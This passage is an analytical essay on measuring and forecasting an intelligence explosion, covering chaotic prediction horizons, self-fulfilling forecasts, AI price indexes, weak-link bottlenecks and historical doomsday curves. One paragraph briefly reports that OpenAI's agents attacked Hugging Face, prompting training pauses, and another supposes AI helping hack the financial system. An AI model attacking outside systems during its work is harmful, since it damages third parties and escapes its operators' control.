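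The chess example is a limited guide to an intelligence explosion. Chess has fixed rules, both players want to win, and ratings summarise thousands of earlier games. There is no comparable record of research by minds far beyond ours, and such minds might not want what we expect. Even in chess, you can know who will win without knowing how long the game will last. Similarly, someone could correctly predict that superhuman AI researchers would find better designs without knowing whether the next one would take them a week or five years. Yudkowsky's reply refutes the claim that a smarter mind is unpredictable in every respect, but we would still need data on speed to forecast how fast such a mind would make progress.

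### When better measurement stops helping

In a chaotic system, such as the weather, small errors grow roughly exponentially until they are as large as the thing being forecast. An initial error e₀ becomes e(t) = e₀e^(st) after t years, where s is the rate at which errors grow. If a forecaster can tolerate an error of up to E, the forecast remains useful until e₀e^(st) = E. Solving for t gives the prediction horizon:

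T = (1/s) ln(E/e₀)

Better measurement helps only a little, because the horizon grows logarithmically as the initial error shrinks. Reducing that error tenfold adds ln(10)/s, or about 2.3/s, to the horizon, no matter how accurate the measurement already was. The table assumes that the forecaster can tolerate an error of 50 per cent.

| Initial error | Horizon at s = 0.5 a year | Horizon at s = 5 a year |
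|---|---|---|
| 10% | 3.2 years | 0.32 years |
| 1% | 7.8 years | 0.78 years |
| 0.1% | 12.4 years | 1.24 years |

Each tenfold reduction in the initial error extends the forecast horizon by 4.6 years when s is 0.5, but by only 0.46 years, or about five and a half months, when s is 5. If an observer starts with a 10 per cent error and s then rises from 0.5 to 5, the observer would have to reduce the initial error to about 5 parts in 100 million to recover the original horizon of 3.2 years, and no statistics office measures anything about research that precisely.

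How predictable a chaotic system is in practice depends on how fast errors grow compared with how far ahead people need to see. The motions of the planets are chaotic, and even the most precise models of the Solar System fail beyond a few tens of millions of years, but astronomers can still produce an accurate almanac for next year. If an intelligence explosion made every relevant process run ten times faster, s would also rise tenfold and the horizon would shrink to a tenth in calendar time, but it would still cover the same number of research cycles. Vinge's wall would move closer for a government that needs two years to pass a law, but not for researchers whose work had sped up equally.

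The values of s here are illustrative, and errors in a growth forecast need not multiply this way. If a quantity grows exponentially and the only uncertainty is its growth rate, the error in the logarithm of its level grows in proportion to time. Overestimating the growth rate by 5 percentage points a year makes the forecast about 22 per cent too high after four years. Measuring the rate ten times more precisely would let the forecaster forecast ten times as far ahead with the same error, a much larger gain than in the chaotic case.

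Measurement errors do more damage to forecasts when growth is faster than exponential. On the curve x = k/(T − t), where T is now the date at which the formula gives infinity, the relative error grows roughly in proportion to x. Suppose T is ten years away and an observer who knows k overestimates the current level by 10 per cent. The forecast will be 50 per cent too high after about 7.3 years. With an initial error of 1 per cent, it takes about 9.7 years to become that inaccurate, and with an error of 0.1 per cent, about 9.97. The first tenfold improvement in accuracy adds almost two and a half years and the second only about three months, because hardly any time is left before T.

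Better measurement also can't remove surprises that come after it. Suppose a forecast has an error of 10 per cent from imperfect data and an independent error of 20 per cent from events nobody can foresee, such as a war or a new algorithm. The typical combined error is √(10² + 20²), or about 22 per cent. Cutting the data error to 1 per cent lowers the combined error only to about 20 per cent. At that point, updating the forecast often makes more sense than spending more on instruments.

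### Forecasts that change what they forecast

Unlike a weather forecast, a forecast of AI progress can change what it predicts, because the people who fund, build and regulate AI may respond to it by slowing down or by investing more. Some earlier writers concluded that a prediction about someone's future can't account for the effect of that person learning it. Wolpert rejected this as a general claim because engineers already use adaptive control theory and Bellman's equations to handle decisions whose effects shape later ones.

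A forecaster can allow for the response with simple arithmetic. Suppose growth will be 45 per cent if nobody expects any, and that each percentage point in a published forecast makes people cautious enough to reduce growth by half a point. Growth will then be 45 − 0.5f, where f is the forecast. If the forecaster ignores the response and publishes 45 per cent, growth will be only 22.5 per cent. A forecast of 30 per cent will be correct, because 45 − 0.5 × 30 = 30.

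A forecast can also help bring about what it predicts, by attracting money. Suppose the outcome is a + bf, where f is the forecast, a is the outcome when the forecast is zero, and b is how strongly the outcome responds to the forecast. The forecast that comes true is then f = a/(1 − b). When a is 4 per cent and b is 0.9, that forecast is 40 per cent, but raising b to 0.92 raises it to 50 per cent. If investors respond that strongly to expectations, a small mistake about their behaviour will cause a large error in the forecast, even when the technical data are excellent.

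Sometimes no single published number can be right. Suppose a government halts large training runs if the official growth forecast exceeds 30 per cent, and growth will be 10 per cent with a halt and 40 per cent without one. A forecast above 30 per cent leads to 10 per cent growth, and any other forecast leads to 40 per cent. Wolpert's question "Will you answer no?" has the same structure. The forecaster can avoid the problem by publishing both figures with their conditions, or by keeping the forecast secret until the year is over. A range of 10 to 40 per cent would also be correct, though it might be too wide to be useful.

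OpenAI's pauses in August 2026 are a modest real example. Reuters (2026) reported in *OpenAI flags possible critical cybersecurity risk in upcoming model Astra* that the company could not rule out that its unreleased model would reach a "critical" level of capability. OpenAI paused internal work on the model that did not meet stricter controls. Axios reported that later that month, after its agents had attacked Hugging Face, OpenAI announced that it had also paused some training of its latest models for two weeks. If a quantity doubles every four months, a two-week halt makes every later value about 8 per cent lower than it would have been without the halt, a difference that could fall within a forecast's error range if that range is sensible. A one-year halt would make later values 87.5 per cent lower, and a warning that prompted one would look badly wrong to anyone who scored it without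 allowing for the halt.

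## Whether everything has to be measured

Each forecast so far tracked a single quantity chosen in advance, such as research output. Choosing that quantity is hard because progress has thousands of parts growing at different rates. People who track only a few may pick the wrong ones, but combining them all requires deciding how much each part counts. The case for measuring everything starts with that decision.

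### The weighting problem

Suppose a field has three parts, which grow by 200, 10 and 1 per cent a year. The growth rate of the whole is a weighted sum of the three rates:

G = w₁g₁ + w₂g₂ + w₃g₃

Here each g is a growth rate, and the weights w add up to 1. With weights of 0.05, 0.35 and 0.60, the whole grows by 14.1 per cent. With weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, it grows by 103.2 per cent. Both results use the same three rates, so the difference comes from the weights and not from how the rates were measured.

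If the parts share a unit, their weights can be calculated directly from the data. A power source that supplies 5 per cent of a country's electricity has a weight of 0.05 in the total. But a mathematical proof, a vaccine and a faster chip have no common unit. Economists usually get round this by weighting things by what people spend on them. That works less well for research, because researchers give many of their results away. Spending can also be misleading during an explosion, because a task that machines take over may become so cheap that its weight shrinks while its output rises sharply.

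Leaving a part out doesn't avoid the problem of choosing weights, because it amounts to giving that part a weight of zero. If an observer with the first set of weights overlooks the fastest part and scales up the other two weights to fill the gap, measured growth drops from 14.1 to 4.3 per cent. The best argument for measuring everything is that nobody knows for certain which parts will matter, so the only way to be sure of not missing one is to measure them all. But even an observer who measured all three parts perfectly could report either 14.1 or 103.2 per cent, depending on the weights. These problems are therefore a stronger objection to a single growth rate for everything than to tracking a few chosen quantities.

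### The price of light

The economist William Nordhaus showed how badly an aggregate can go wrong. Statisticians estimate the growth of real output by removing the effect of rising prices from the growth of spending. If their price index overstates inflation, they underestimate growth. The risk is greatest over long periods, because much of what people buy today did not exist two centuries ago and has no earlier price to compare.

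Nordhaus (1996), in *Do Real-Output and Real-Wage Measures Capture Reality?*, got round this by studying only lighting, because illumination is the same service whatever produces it. He estimated how efficiently people had produced light since Babylonian times and used this to calculate its true price. Since the early nineteenth century, traditional indexes have overstated the growth in the price of light by a factor of between 900 and 1,600. Spread evenly over about 190 years, the error is 3.6 to 4 per cent a year, as large as the growth rates statisticians usually try to measure.

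Such an error can arise, for example, when a new lamp costs the same as the old one but gives ten times as much light. An index of lamp prices shows no change, although the price of light has fallen by 90 per cent.

Nordhaus's history of lighting supports the suspicion that familiar aggregates can miss enormous change, though one service isn't enough to establish how large the error is for the whole economy. But he found the error without measuring everything, because he had one quantity, light, whose meaning is unusually stable.

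### The price of AI

AI models are much less convenient, because what they can do keeps changing. Louis Yiven Zhu of the Oxford Internet Institute tried to allow for this in *The Price of Intelligence* (2026), a study of what companies charge for text and code models. Zhu combined 21,024 posted prices with a capability scale estimated from 4,605 scores on benchmarks, which are standard tests for AI models. Companies usually charge by the token, a small piece of text.

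Zhu compared two ways of measuring the price per token between January 2025 and July 2026. A matched-model index, which follows the price of each model from month to month, fell by about 7 per cent a year. A hedonic index, which estimates the price of a given level of capability whichever model provides it, fell by about 40 per cent a year (95 per cent interval: 10 to 59 per cent). The average posted price rose slightly, so all of the hedonic decline came from better models at similar prices. The matched-model index does not capture this improvement because a new model enters it only in its second month on sale, too late for its gains over older models to count. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics uses the matched-model method for software in its consumer price index.

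Weighting models by how much customers used them made a large difference in the one group where Zhu could test it. For 56 models in 2025, a hedonic index that counted each listing equally fell by 86 per cent a year, while the usage-weighted index fell by 95 per cent.

The capability scale had a less obvious effect. Zhu suspected that six of the benchmarks linking older and newer models had leaked into training data. Removing them hardly changed the ranking of the models, but it reduced the annual fall in price from 40 to 29 per cent under the main method, a difference that could be due to chance. Under a method that ignored errors in the capability estimates, it reduced the fall from 59 to 32 per cent, which is unlikely to be due to chance. A ranking doesn't show how far apart the models are, which was also the problem with Hutter's two ways of scoring chess programs.

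The result also depends on the dates. Two months, February and September 2025, account for half of the decline under the main method. From January to July 2026, the index did not fall. Someone who measured only those seven months would have reported stable prices, rather than the collapse they would have found in 2025.

Zhu also tried to estimate the price of a completed task, which depends on both the number of tokens used and the price per token. One version of this index, starting in April 2025, rose by 36 per cent a year. Another, starting in September 2025, rose by 120 per cent a year, and a third, starting in March 2026, fell by 38 per cent a year. The versions also differ in method, and all three are uncertain enough to be consistent with no change. The main weakness is that the token counts come from a single measurement in the summer of 2026, which Zhu applied to every earlier month.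 Zhu claimed in the first version of *The Price of Intelligence* (2026) that the price per task had stopped falling, but withdrew that result in the revision.

Posted prices may also differ from what customers pay. Fortune (2026) reported figures from Ramp, a corporate spending platform, showing that the average price American businesses paid per million tokens fell by about 41 per cent from its March peak, from $1.15 to 68 cents. The average could fall like this even with a flat index of posted prices, partly because customers can switch to cheaper models. The share of usage going to the most advanced models fell from about 53 per cent in early August to 45 per cent by September. If those models cost $2 per million tokens and the rest cost 20 cents, that shift would lower the average by about 12 per cent without any company changing its prices.

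Prices are only one aspect of AI progress, and this market has thousands of public price records. The estimate still depends on the choice of weights, dates and capability scale. A survey of everything would have to make similar choices for thousands of other products and activities, many of which have far worse records.

### What a sample can miss

Statistical offices price only a sample of what shops sell, and the accuracy of a random sample depends mainly on its own size. If the growth rates of different activities typically lie about 5 percentage points from their average, a random sample of 400 will usually estimate that average to within half a point. It makes little difference whether the economy contains ten thousand activities or ten million. Estimating an average therefore doesn't require measuring everything, provided people can agree on what to average.

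An explosion may begin in one unrepresentative sector, which a small random sample would probably miss. Suppose one activity in a thousand starts growing by 200 per cent a year while the others carry on as before. A random sample of 50 activities has only a 5 per cent chance of including it. If the sample does include it, the sample average rises by about 4 percentage points, and a careful statistician might reject the odd figure as a mistake.

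A better approach is to choose some sectors deliberately, much as seismologists put instruments near known faults. This requires a theory of where an explosion could start. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* describes three loops that could drive one. In the software loop, AI improves the algorithms, data and training methods behind later AI. The other two loops involve chip technology and chip production. In *Once AI research is automated, will AI progress accelerate?*, Forethought put the chance that each loop could sustain accelerating progress by itself at about 50 per cent for software, 65 per cent for chip technology and 80 per cent for chip production.

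These odds are judgements, and monitors still have reason to start with software rather than chip factories. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) gives two reasons. AI systems are improving rapidly at software research, and a company can put a better system to work on it almost immediately, whereas better hardware usually takes years of manufacturing and construction. But by these estimates the software loop, which could start fastest, is also the least likely to keep going alone, so monitors have to watch the chip industry too. Checking a small random sample of other sectors would take little effort and would help if the theory behind these choices is mistaken.

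### Early and late warnings

A simple model with a driving part, x, and a much larger remainder, y, shows how much the choice of quantity matters. The driving part might be AI research and the remainder the rest of the economy. They follow these equations, with time in years:

x′ = 0.5x

y′ = 0.1x + 0.02y

At the start, x is 1 and y is 100. Each year, x grows by 50 per cent, while y grows by 2 per cent and also gains an amount equal to a tenth of x.

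| Year | x | y | Growth rate of x | Growth rate of y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 100 | 50% | 2.1% |
| 5 | 12 | 113 | 50% | 3.1% |
| 10 | 148 | 153 | 50% | 11.7% |
| 15 | 1,808 | 511 | 50% | 37% |

The growth rate of y is 0.02 + 0.1x/y, so x has little effect while it is tiny compared with y. After five years x has grown twelvefold, but the growth rate of y has risen by only one percentage point, which could be mistaken for an ordinary good year. It reaches 4 per cent after about 6.3 years, when x is 23 times its original size. Measuring the driving part therefore gives an earlier warning than measuring the whole, and a more detailed survey of y would hardly help.

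The early warning is useful only if x drives y. If y gains a thousandth of x each year instead of a tenth, its growth rate is only 3.3 per cent in year 15, and it takes off nearly ten years later. An observer who measured x alone would see the same figures in both cases. The strength of the link is also hardest to measure when the warning would be most valuable, because x at first adds only a tenth of a percentage point to the growth of y.

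The equations contain no feedback loop, because x grows at a constant rate regardless of y, yet the growth of y accelerates. As with Kurzweil's equations, the acceleration alone doesn't show that AI is improving AI.

### How bottlenecks change the weights

The link between the driving part and the rest may also weaken, because when most of a process speeds up, the parts that remain slow take up more of the total time. If 90 per cent of a job is automated and runs 100 times faster, the total time falls from 1 to 0.1 + 0.9/100, or 0.109, and the slow tenth takes 92 per cent of it. The whole job runs only 9.2 times faster, and even infinite speed in the automated part would make it only 10 times faster. Doubling the speed of the automated part again would raise the overall gain from 9.2 to 9.6, while doubling the speed of the slow part would raise it to 17. Timing the slow tasks is therefore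 more useful for predicting the speed of the whole job.

Economists call such tasks weak links. In *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, Jones and Tonetti (2026) modelled the economy as a set of tasks to separate the sources of past US growth. In their account, the main benefit of automation is that rapidly improving machines replace slowly improving people in more and more tasks. Within tasks, the productivity of capital, which includes machines, grew at least 3 percentage points a year faster than that of labour. The paper's figures are preliminary. An earlier abstract, posted on the blog Marginal Revolution (2026), gave a gap of at least 5 points for a slightly different comparison. Markus' Academy's *Past Automation and Future AI* (2026), a summary of a talk by the two economists, puts automation's share of past growth at around half.

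Jones and Tonetti's slides for *Past Automation and Future AI* (2026) define weak links by an elasticity of substitution below 1. Roughly, this means that having much more of one task does little to make up for a shortage of another. The table shows what difference this makes for the three parts from the weighting problem, which start from the first set of weights and keep growing by 200, 10 and 1 per cent a year. In the middle column the parts add up, and in the last column they are weak links with an elasticity of one half, which gives the same formula as the job above.

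| Year | Growth of the whole if the parts add up | Growth of the whole if the parts are weak links |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14.1% | 7.7% |
| 2 | 30.2% | 5.2% |
| 3 | 63.8% | 4.2% |
| 4 | 113.1% | 3.8% |

Each part grows at a constant rate in both columns. When the parts add up, the fastest one makes up more of the total each year until it dominates. When they are weak links, the fastest part soon stops mattering and total growth falls towards the rate of the slowest. The weights are therefore only partly a matter of choice. Knowing how easily one part can replace another lets observers work out how the weights will change, which makes it more useful than measuring another thousand growth rates.

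Weak links can make spectacular progress in one sector look small. Software is about 2 per cent of US output. With an elasticity of one half, an infinite amount of today's software would make the country only about 2 per cent richer. *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (Jones, 2026) concludes that faster growth requires automating the vast majority of the weak links. Jones adds that weak links may speed up the risks while slowing the benefits, because breaking one link can damage the whole chain. An AI system that is superhuman at software engineering could help someone hack the financial system long before the system's effects showed up in output figures.

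People disagree about how long the slow links will last. In *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, Coey (2026) cites simulations by Jones and Tonetti in which output is 4 per cent higher by 2040 and a growth explosion might become detectable some time after 2100. In their fastest scenario, growth reaches 13 per cent a year by 2040, according to Bayesian Investor's *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026). The blogger expects at least 30 per cent by then, largely because he thinks automation will come sooner. Past data can't settle this, since no economy has yet automated nearly all of its tasks. Chan and colleagues, who take the possibility of an explosion seriously, admit that there are no good data on which research tasks will stay hard to automate.

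### When the links matter more than the parts

Connections between sectors can create bottlenecks that hold growth back, but they can also speed it up. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin, Houlden and Korinek, 2026) models an innovation network in which research and automation in one sector make research in others more productive. Growth slows as new ideas become harder to find, but automating research can offset this through spillovers between sectors and through higher output, which pays for more research. Growth becomes explosive if these two effects together outweigh the diminishing returns to research. *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, a plain-language account by the same economists in World Commerce Review, expresses this condition in money. Each dollar the economy spends on running AI models must eventually return more than a dollar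 of output.

A simplified example shows why measuring each sector separately isn't enough. Suppose a 1 per cent improvement in software leads to a further 0.6 per cent improvement in the next round of research, and the same is true of chips. Each loop fades on its own, as the improvements shrink from 1 per cent to 0.6, then 0.36. Now suppose a 1 per cent improvement in either technology also improves the other by 0.5 per cent in the next round. If both start with a 1 per cent improvement, the next round brings 1.1 per cent in each, then 1.21, and growth keeps accelerating. If the effect on the other technology is 0.3 per cent instead, each round brings only 0.9 times as much improvement as the last, and growth fades again.

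In a sense, this is a stronger reason to measure everything than the weighting problem. Three sectors have nine possible effects on themselves and each other, and a thousand sectors have a million. But an observer can notice the acceleration without measuring each effect. In the example, an observer who records only software sees improvements of 1, 1.1 and 1.21 per cent, because the help from chips is already included in software's figures. The observer would need to measure the effects separately to learn why growth is accelerating, or what would happen if chip production stopped.

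The model also allows for bottlenecks. As Chan and colleagues describe the result, automation that advances fast enough in both software and hardware research could in principle cause an intelligence explosion even if some tasks remain hard to automate. (Davidson and Korinek co-wrote both papers, so this is not an independent endorsement.) The result doesn't contradict the arithmetic of the slow tenth, which assumes that the tenth stays slow. If the slow share keeps shrinking quickly, the limit keeps rising. How quickly AI takes over the remaining tasks is therefore one of the most useful things to measure.

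### The quantities each task needs

Noticing an acceleration takes the least data. One good measure of output from a sector likely to drive it may be enough, if people record it often, by calendar date, and in a unit whose meaning doesn't change. Chan and colleagues suggest measuring improvements in algorithmic efficiency, meaning reductions in the computing power needed for a given result. A score that combines many benchmarks, such as the Epoch Capabilities Index, covers more abilities, but its growth depends on how its scale is spaced. A second measure, from the chip industry, would protect against tracking the wrong feedback loop.

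To separate AI's contribution from that of more money and chips, an observer also needs to know how many researchers there are, how much computing power they use for experiments, and how much research AI systems do. Chan and colleagues want companies to report how they divide research spending among people, computing power for experiments, and computing power for running AI researchers. National output can't replace these figures because it combines AI's effect with everything else that affects growth.

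To date the onset, an observer has to measure both the share of research that AI does and the pace of AI progress. Either measure can mislead alone, because AI could write nearly all the code without progress speeding up, or a large increase in investment could speed up progress with little help from AI. The observer also needs evidence that each round of improvement is making the next one larger or faster, and an agreed threshold, which does not yet exist.

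Forecasting what follows needs the longest list of measurements, including the returns to research effort, the supply of data and computing power, the tasks that AI still can't do, and steps such as long training runs that are hard to shorten. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* adds how far research can run in parallel, since a million AI researchers may not be much faster than a thousand if each experiment depends on the last. Some of these quantities are poorly defined, including the "software quality" that growth models treat as a single number. But the list covers a small part of the world, and it grows only when someone asks about a particular consequence. A health ministry that wants to know whether vaccines could keep up with AI-designed viruses has to measure how long vaccines take to make, distribute and administer, but not how fast the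 rest of the economy is growing.

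## Evidence from long series of population, output and historical milestones

People have looked for acceleration in records that go back much further than any for AI, including lists of major events since the Big Bang and estimates of world population or economic output over thousands of years. Several found that growth had sped up over the long run, and fitted curves that reach infinity on a particular date. The best known of these dates is 13 November 2026, so the forecast can now be checked.

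### Lists of milestones

Kevin Drum misread the logarithmic axis of Kurzweil's *Countdown to Singularity*, a chart of the gaps between major events, when he extended it to the present. The choice of events is a more basic weakness of such charts.

Theodore Modis, a physicist and forecaster, says that a central graph in Kurzweil's book uses data Modis had collected for his own work. In *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen* (2012), he draws the opposite conclusion from the same data, that change is near its peak and will soon slow down. He took 302 dates from timelines by various specialists and grouped them into 28 milestones, from the Big Bang to the internet. He admits that the data are weak. He supplied the dates for one timeline himself, another consisted of his own guesses, and a third came from a biology professor's class assignment.

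Modis had no direct measure of how much each milestone changed the world. He defined a milestone's importance as the change it introduced multiplied by the time until the next milestone, and assumed that all 28 were about equally important. The change on his chart is therefore I/Δt, where I is the common importance and Δt is the gap before the next milestone, so it depends only on the gap. A milestone followed by a gap of 50 years counts as twice as much change as one followed by a gap of 100 years.

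He then fitted two curves: an exponential, and the bell-shaped rate of growth along an S-curve, which starts like an exponential but flattens towards a ceiling. Both fit the past well but give completely different forecasts.

| Milestone | Exponential | S-curve |
|---|---|---|
| 29 | 2009 | 2033 |
| 30 | 2015 | 2078 |
| 31 | 2018 | 2146 |
| 32 | 2020 | 2270 |
| 33 | 2021 | 2515 |

On the exponential, a new milestone would arrive every six days by 2022, and infinite change would follow within a year. On the S-curve, the rate of change peaked in the mid-1990s. Modis preferred the S-curve mainly because, in 2012, he could see no candidate for the milestone due in 2009. The exponential has clearly failed, but the S-curve may be wrong too, because a list made today would probably include the AI systems of the early 2020s, which arrived about ten years ahead of the S-curve's schedule. Modis could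 reply that these systems aren't as important as the internet or the transistor, and there is no rule for deciding whether they are.

Andrey Korotayev (2018), in *The 21st Century Singularity and its Big History Implications*, reanalysed the milestones that Kurzweil took from Modis. He found that a simple hyperbola, close to k/(T − t), fits them almost perfectly and reaches infinity around 2029. A separate list by the Russian physicist Alexander Panov gave about 2027. Korotayev took the date as a sign of a turning point after which change would slow down, rather than of an explosion. His view is therefore closer to Modis's than to Kurzweil's.

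The close fit is weaker evidence for the date than it seems. Modis counted years back from 2000. Counting from 2029 instead raises the age of the Renaissance milestone from 539 to 568 years, or about 5 per cent, and hardly affects anything older. But it raises the age of the internet milestone from 5 to 34 years. The fitted date therefore depends almost entirely on the last few entries, which are also the hardest to judge.

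### How memory can create the trend

Lists like these can show acceleration even if there was none. Suppose important events happen at a steady rate, but the chance that an event gets onto the list is inversely proportional to its age. An event from 1,000 years ago is then half as likely to appear as one from 500 years ago. The period from 1,000 to 500 years ago is also twice as long as the period from 500 to 250 years ago, so each adds the same number of entries. If the list has c/u entries per year at age u, the number with ages between s and 2s is

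∫ (c/u) du = c ln 2

which doesn't depend on s. The typical gap between entries of age s is s/c, so gaps grow in proportion to age and form a straight line on Kurzweil's chart. Modis's list has roughly this pattern. From the internet back to the Big Bang, each milestone is on average about 2.2 times as old as the next.

Modis raises this possibility himself in an afterthought. Someone had told him that Facebook belonged on the list because it was as important as the internet. He wondered whether Thomas Edison would have agreed, or whether people in a thousand years would know what the internet was. He concedes that fading memory alone would be enough to explain the exponential pattern.

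The way he grouped events adds to the problem. One of his milestones covers modern physics, radio, electricity, the car and the aeroplane, while the first flowering plants are a separate milestone. Recent change would look faster if the modern group were split into five, and slower if it were merged with the next group. He also found his clusters by sorting dates into intervals that are wider for older dates, which tends to place older milestones further apart.

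History may still have accelerated, but researchers can't use milestone lists to distinguish a real acceleration from fading memory of older events unless they fix the rule for choosing events in advance and apply it equally to every period. Population is a better measure in this respect because its unit, one person, is the same in every century.

### The doomsday equation

In 1960 the physicist Heinz von Foerster and his students Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot published an article in *Science* whose title gave the date of doomsday as Friday 13 November 2026. They calculated that the human population would approach infinity on that day, and wrote that our great-great-grandchildren would "be squeezed to death" rather than starve.

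Their argument starts from a difference between people and other animals. Crowding usually slows the growth of a population, because its members compete for food and space. People can communicate and cooperate, so a larger population might protect its members better and grow faster. If N is the population, the growth rate is then a₀N^(1/k), where a₀ and k are constants, and the population follows

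N = K/(t₀ − t)^k

Von Foerster and his two co-authors fitted this curve to 24 estimates of world population from the time of Christ to 1958. They found k = 0.990 ± 0.009, K = 179 billion ± 14 billion and t₀ = 2026.87 ± 5.5 years. Because k is so close to 1, the curve is almost exactly K/(t₀ − t). With the stated error, the date at which the curve reaches infinity could fall anywhere from 2021 to 2032, so naming a Friday the 13th was showmanship. The historian Alan MacEachern notes that von Foerster had trained as a magician, and writes in *Dr. Doom and the Housewife* that readers couldn't tell whether the article was a warning, a satire or a mathematical trick, because he never broke character.

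The table compares the formula's predictions with the actual population, in billions. The predictions are for mid-year, except the last, which is for a month before doomsday.

| Date | Formula | Actual |
|---|---|---|
| About 1800 | 0.8 | 1 |
| 1927 | 1.9 | 2 |
| 1974 | 3.6 | 4 |
| 1987 | 4.7 | 5 |
| 1999 | 6.8 | 6 |
| 2022 | 42 | 8 |
| October 2026 | about 2,000 | 8.3 |

The last population figure comes from Popular Science's *In 1960, scientists predicted the world would end on November 13, 2026* (2026), and it can't change much in one more month. The formula gives an infinite population on November 13, 2026.

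For about thirty years, though, the formula did well. MacEachern's research, reported in Último Segundo's *Estudo de 1960 previu o fim do mundo em 13 de novembro* (2026), found that it was more accurate than most demographers in the 1970s and 1980s. When it was wrong, it underestimated the population. The systems theorist Stuart Umpleby's website lists follow-up papers including "Is Doomsday on Target?" (1975) and his own "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule" (1987).

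Accounts differ on when the population fell behind the formula. SciTechDaily's *Scientists Predicted Humanity Would End on November 13, 2026* (2026) gives about 1993. The mathematician Brad Willms, in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?*, says the population was still ahead in 1994, while *End of the world in 2026?*, a physics web page, puts the change around 2000. Small errors in population estimates can explain these differences. In the early 1990s the formula's prediction was growing by about 3 per cent a year and the population by about 1.5 per cent, so an error of 3 per cent in a population estimate would move the crossing point by two years.

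The growth rate had fallen below the formula's much earlier. Between 1927 and 1974 the population grew by an average of 1.5 per cent a year, slightly faster than the formula's 1.3 per cent. Between 1974 and 1987 it grew by 1.7 per cent a year, but the formula required 2.2 per cent. The population was still above the formula's prediction in 1987 only because of its earlier lead. Joel Cohen, a mathematical biologist, told Popular Science that population growth reached its all-time peak in the early 1960s, just after the article appeared. He said of von Foerster, "He got the picture right just as that picture ceased to be right." Someone who tracked only the size of the population would have noticed the departure from the formula about thirty years late.

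The doubling times show the same break. World population took about 127 years to grow from one billion to two, 47 years to reach four, and 48 years to reach eight. An observer in 1974 who had seen the doubling time fall from 127 years to 47 could have assumed that it would keep shrinking in the same proportion, so that the next doubling would end in about 1991 and the population would become infinite around 2002. The doubling times up to 1974 did not show that growth was about to leave the curve.

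### Why the curve broke

"Doomsday: Friday, 13 November, A.D. 2026", the 1960 paper that introduced the doomsday equation, argued that its forecast deserved more confidence as the date approached. It calculated that Charlemagne could have predicted doomsday to within 300 years from the population data of his time, Elizabeth I to within 110 years and Napoleon to within 30. With the data available in 1960, the margin was about 10 years. These margins assume that population continues to follow the same curve. They leave out the chance that it won't, which in 1960 was nearly all of the risk that the forecast would be wrong.

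The population boom also had a different cause from the one in the equation. The demographer Dean Spears told Popular Science that better nutrition, sanitation and medicine kept more children alive, while people weren't having many more of them. Falling death rates can only raise growth so far, because they can't go below zero. Suppose births add 4 per cent a year to a population and deaths remove 3.5 per cent, for growth of half a per cent. If deaths fall to 1 per cent, growth rises sixfold, to 3 per cent. Ending death altogether would then add only one more percentage point. Families also tend to have fewer children once most of them survive, and the global birth rate is now slightly less than half what it was in 1960.

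Total population combines births and deaths, so it can't show which of them is driving growth or how much further either can change. Demographers who tracked the two separately had a better chance of seeing the limit, and according to Spears, experts at the time understood where the growth was coming from. Some of them wrote to *Science* calling the article "manifestly absurd".

The forecast can be defended as conditional. The paper said only that the population would approach infinity if it kept growing as it had for two thousand years, and it urged people to cut the birth rate by half. Growth did not continue that way. But anyone using such a forecast mainly needs to know whether the trend will continue.

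S-curves are also hard to extrapolate, because someone has to estimate the ceiling. Modis fitted one to world population from 1900 to 2009, and it was already flattening. He fitted another to population since the time of Christ, using data at 50-year intervals, which hid the recent slowdown. That curve rose to a ceiling of 1.75 trillion people by 2700, with an uncertainty of up to 75 per cent either way. Early on, an S-curve looks almost the same as an exponential. By his calculation, the two differ by only 15 per cent when growth has reached 13 per cent of the ceiling.

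### Fitting dates to economic output

Von Foerster and his students assumed that people cooperate better as their numbers grow. *Population Growth and Technological Change*, by the economist Michael Kremer (1993), gave a more specific reason for the acceleration. If each person has the same small chance of inventing something that others can copy, a larger population will have more ideas. Better technology then produces more food, which supports more people. Kremer's model implies that the growth rate rises in proportion to the population, and estimates going back a million years roughly follow that pattern until the twentieth century.

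Kremer also used a test that doesn't need a reliable estimate of world population. When the ice sheets melted at the end of the last ice age, rising seas cut off the Americas, Australia and Tasmania from the Old World. If more people produce more ideas, the larger regions should have advanced faster. By about 1500, the Old World had the most advanced technology, followed by the Americas, Australia and Tasmania, which is also their order by size. There are only a few regions, and they differ in climate, crops and animals, so this supports the mechanism without proving it. Kremer did not forecast a date when population would become infinite, because he allowed for people having fewer children as they grow richer, which breaks the link between better technology and a larger population.

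In *Finite-time singularity in the dynamics of the world population, economic and financial indices* (2001), Anders Johansen and Didier Sornette argued that population and output had both grown faster than exponentially for most of recorded history, and that both were consistent with a singularity in 2052, give or take 10 years. They expected an abrupt change to a new kind of growth, not infinite growth, and thought the change had already begun because population growth had peaked around 1970.

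The error ranges in these papers are hard to trust. Von Foerster's runs from 2021 to 2032 and Johansen and Sornette's from 2042 to 2062, so they don't overlap, even though both rest partly on the history of world population. *End of the world in 2026?* also reports that the doomsday equation fits reasonably well with the infinite date moved to about 2100 and k raised to 1.17, so the curve is more flexible than a single fitted date suggests.

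*Modeling the Human Trajectory* (Roodman 2020) adds random shocks to a model in which output feeds back into growth, so that actual history is only one of many paths the world economy could have taken. The model gives a probability for each possible explosion date. Fitted to estimates of world output since 10,000 BC, it put the median date at 2047. But growth was faster than the model expected during the Industrial Revolution and slower than it expected in recent decades. Independent shocks shouldn't push growth in the same direction for decades, so the model must be missing some lasting influence. Roodman didn't take the prediction of infinite output literally, but saw it as a sign that the world economy is less stable than steady growth suggests.

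Ben Garfinkel criticised the data behind all such models in *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* (2020). Estimates of population and output thousands of years ago are largely guesswork, and small differences between guesses can change the growth rate a great deal. If the population grew from 4 million to 5 million over 5,000 years, it grew by about 0.0045 per cent a year. If it started at 2 million instead, it grew about four times as fast. Without the ancient figures, much of the apparent acceleration comes from one episode, the Industrial Revolution.

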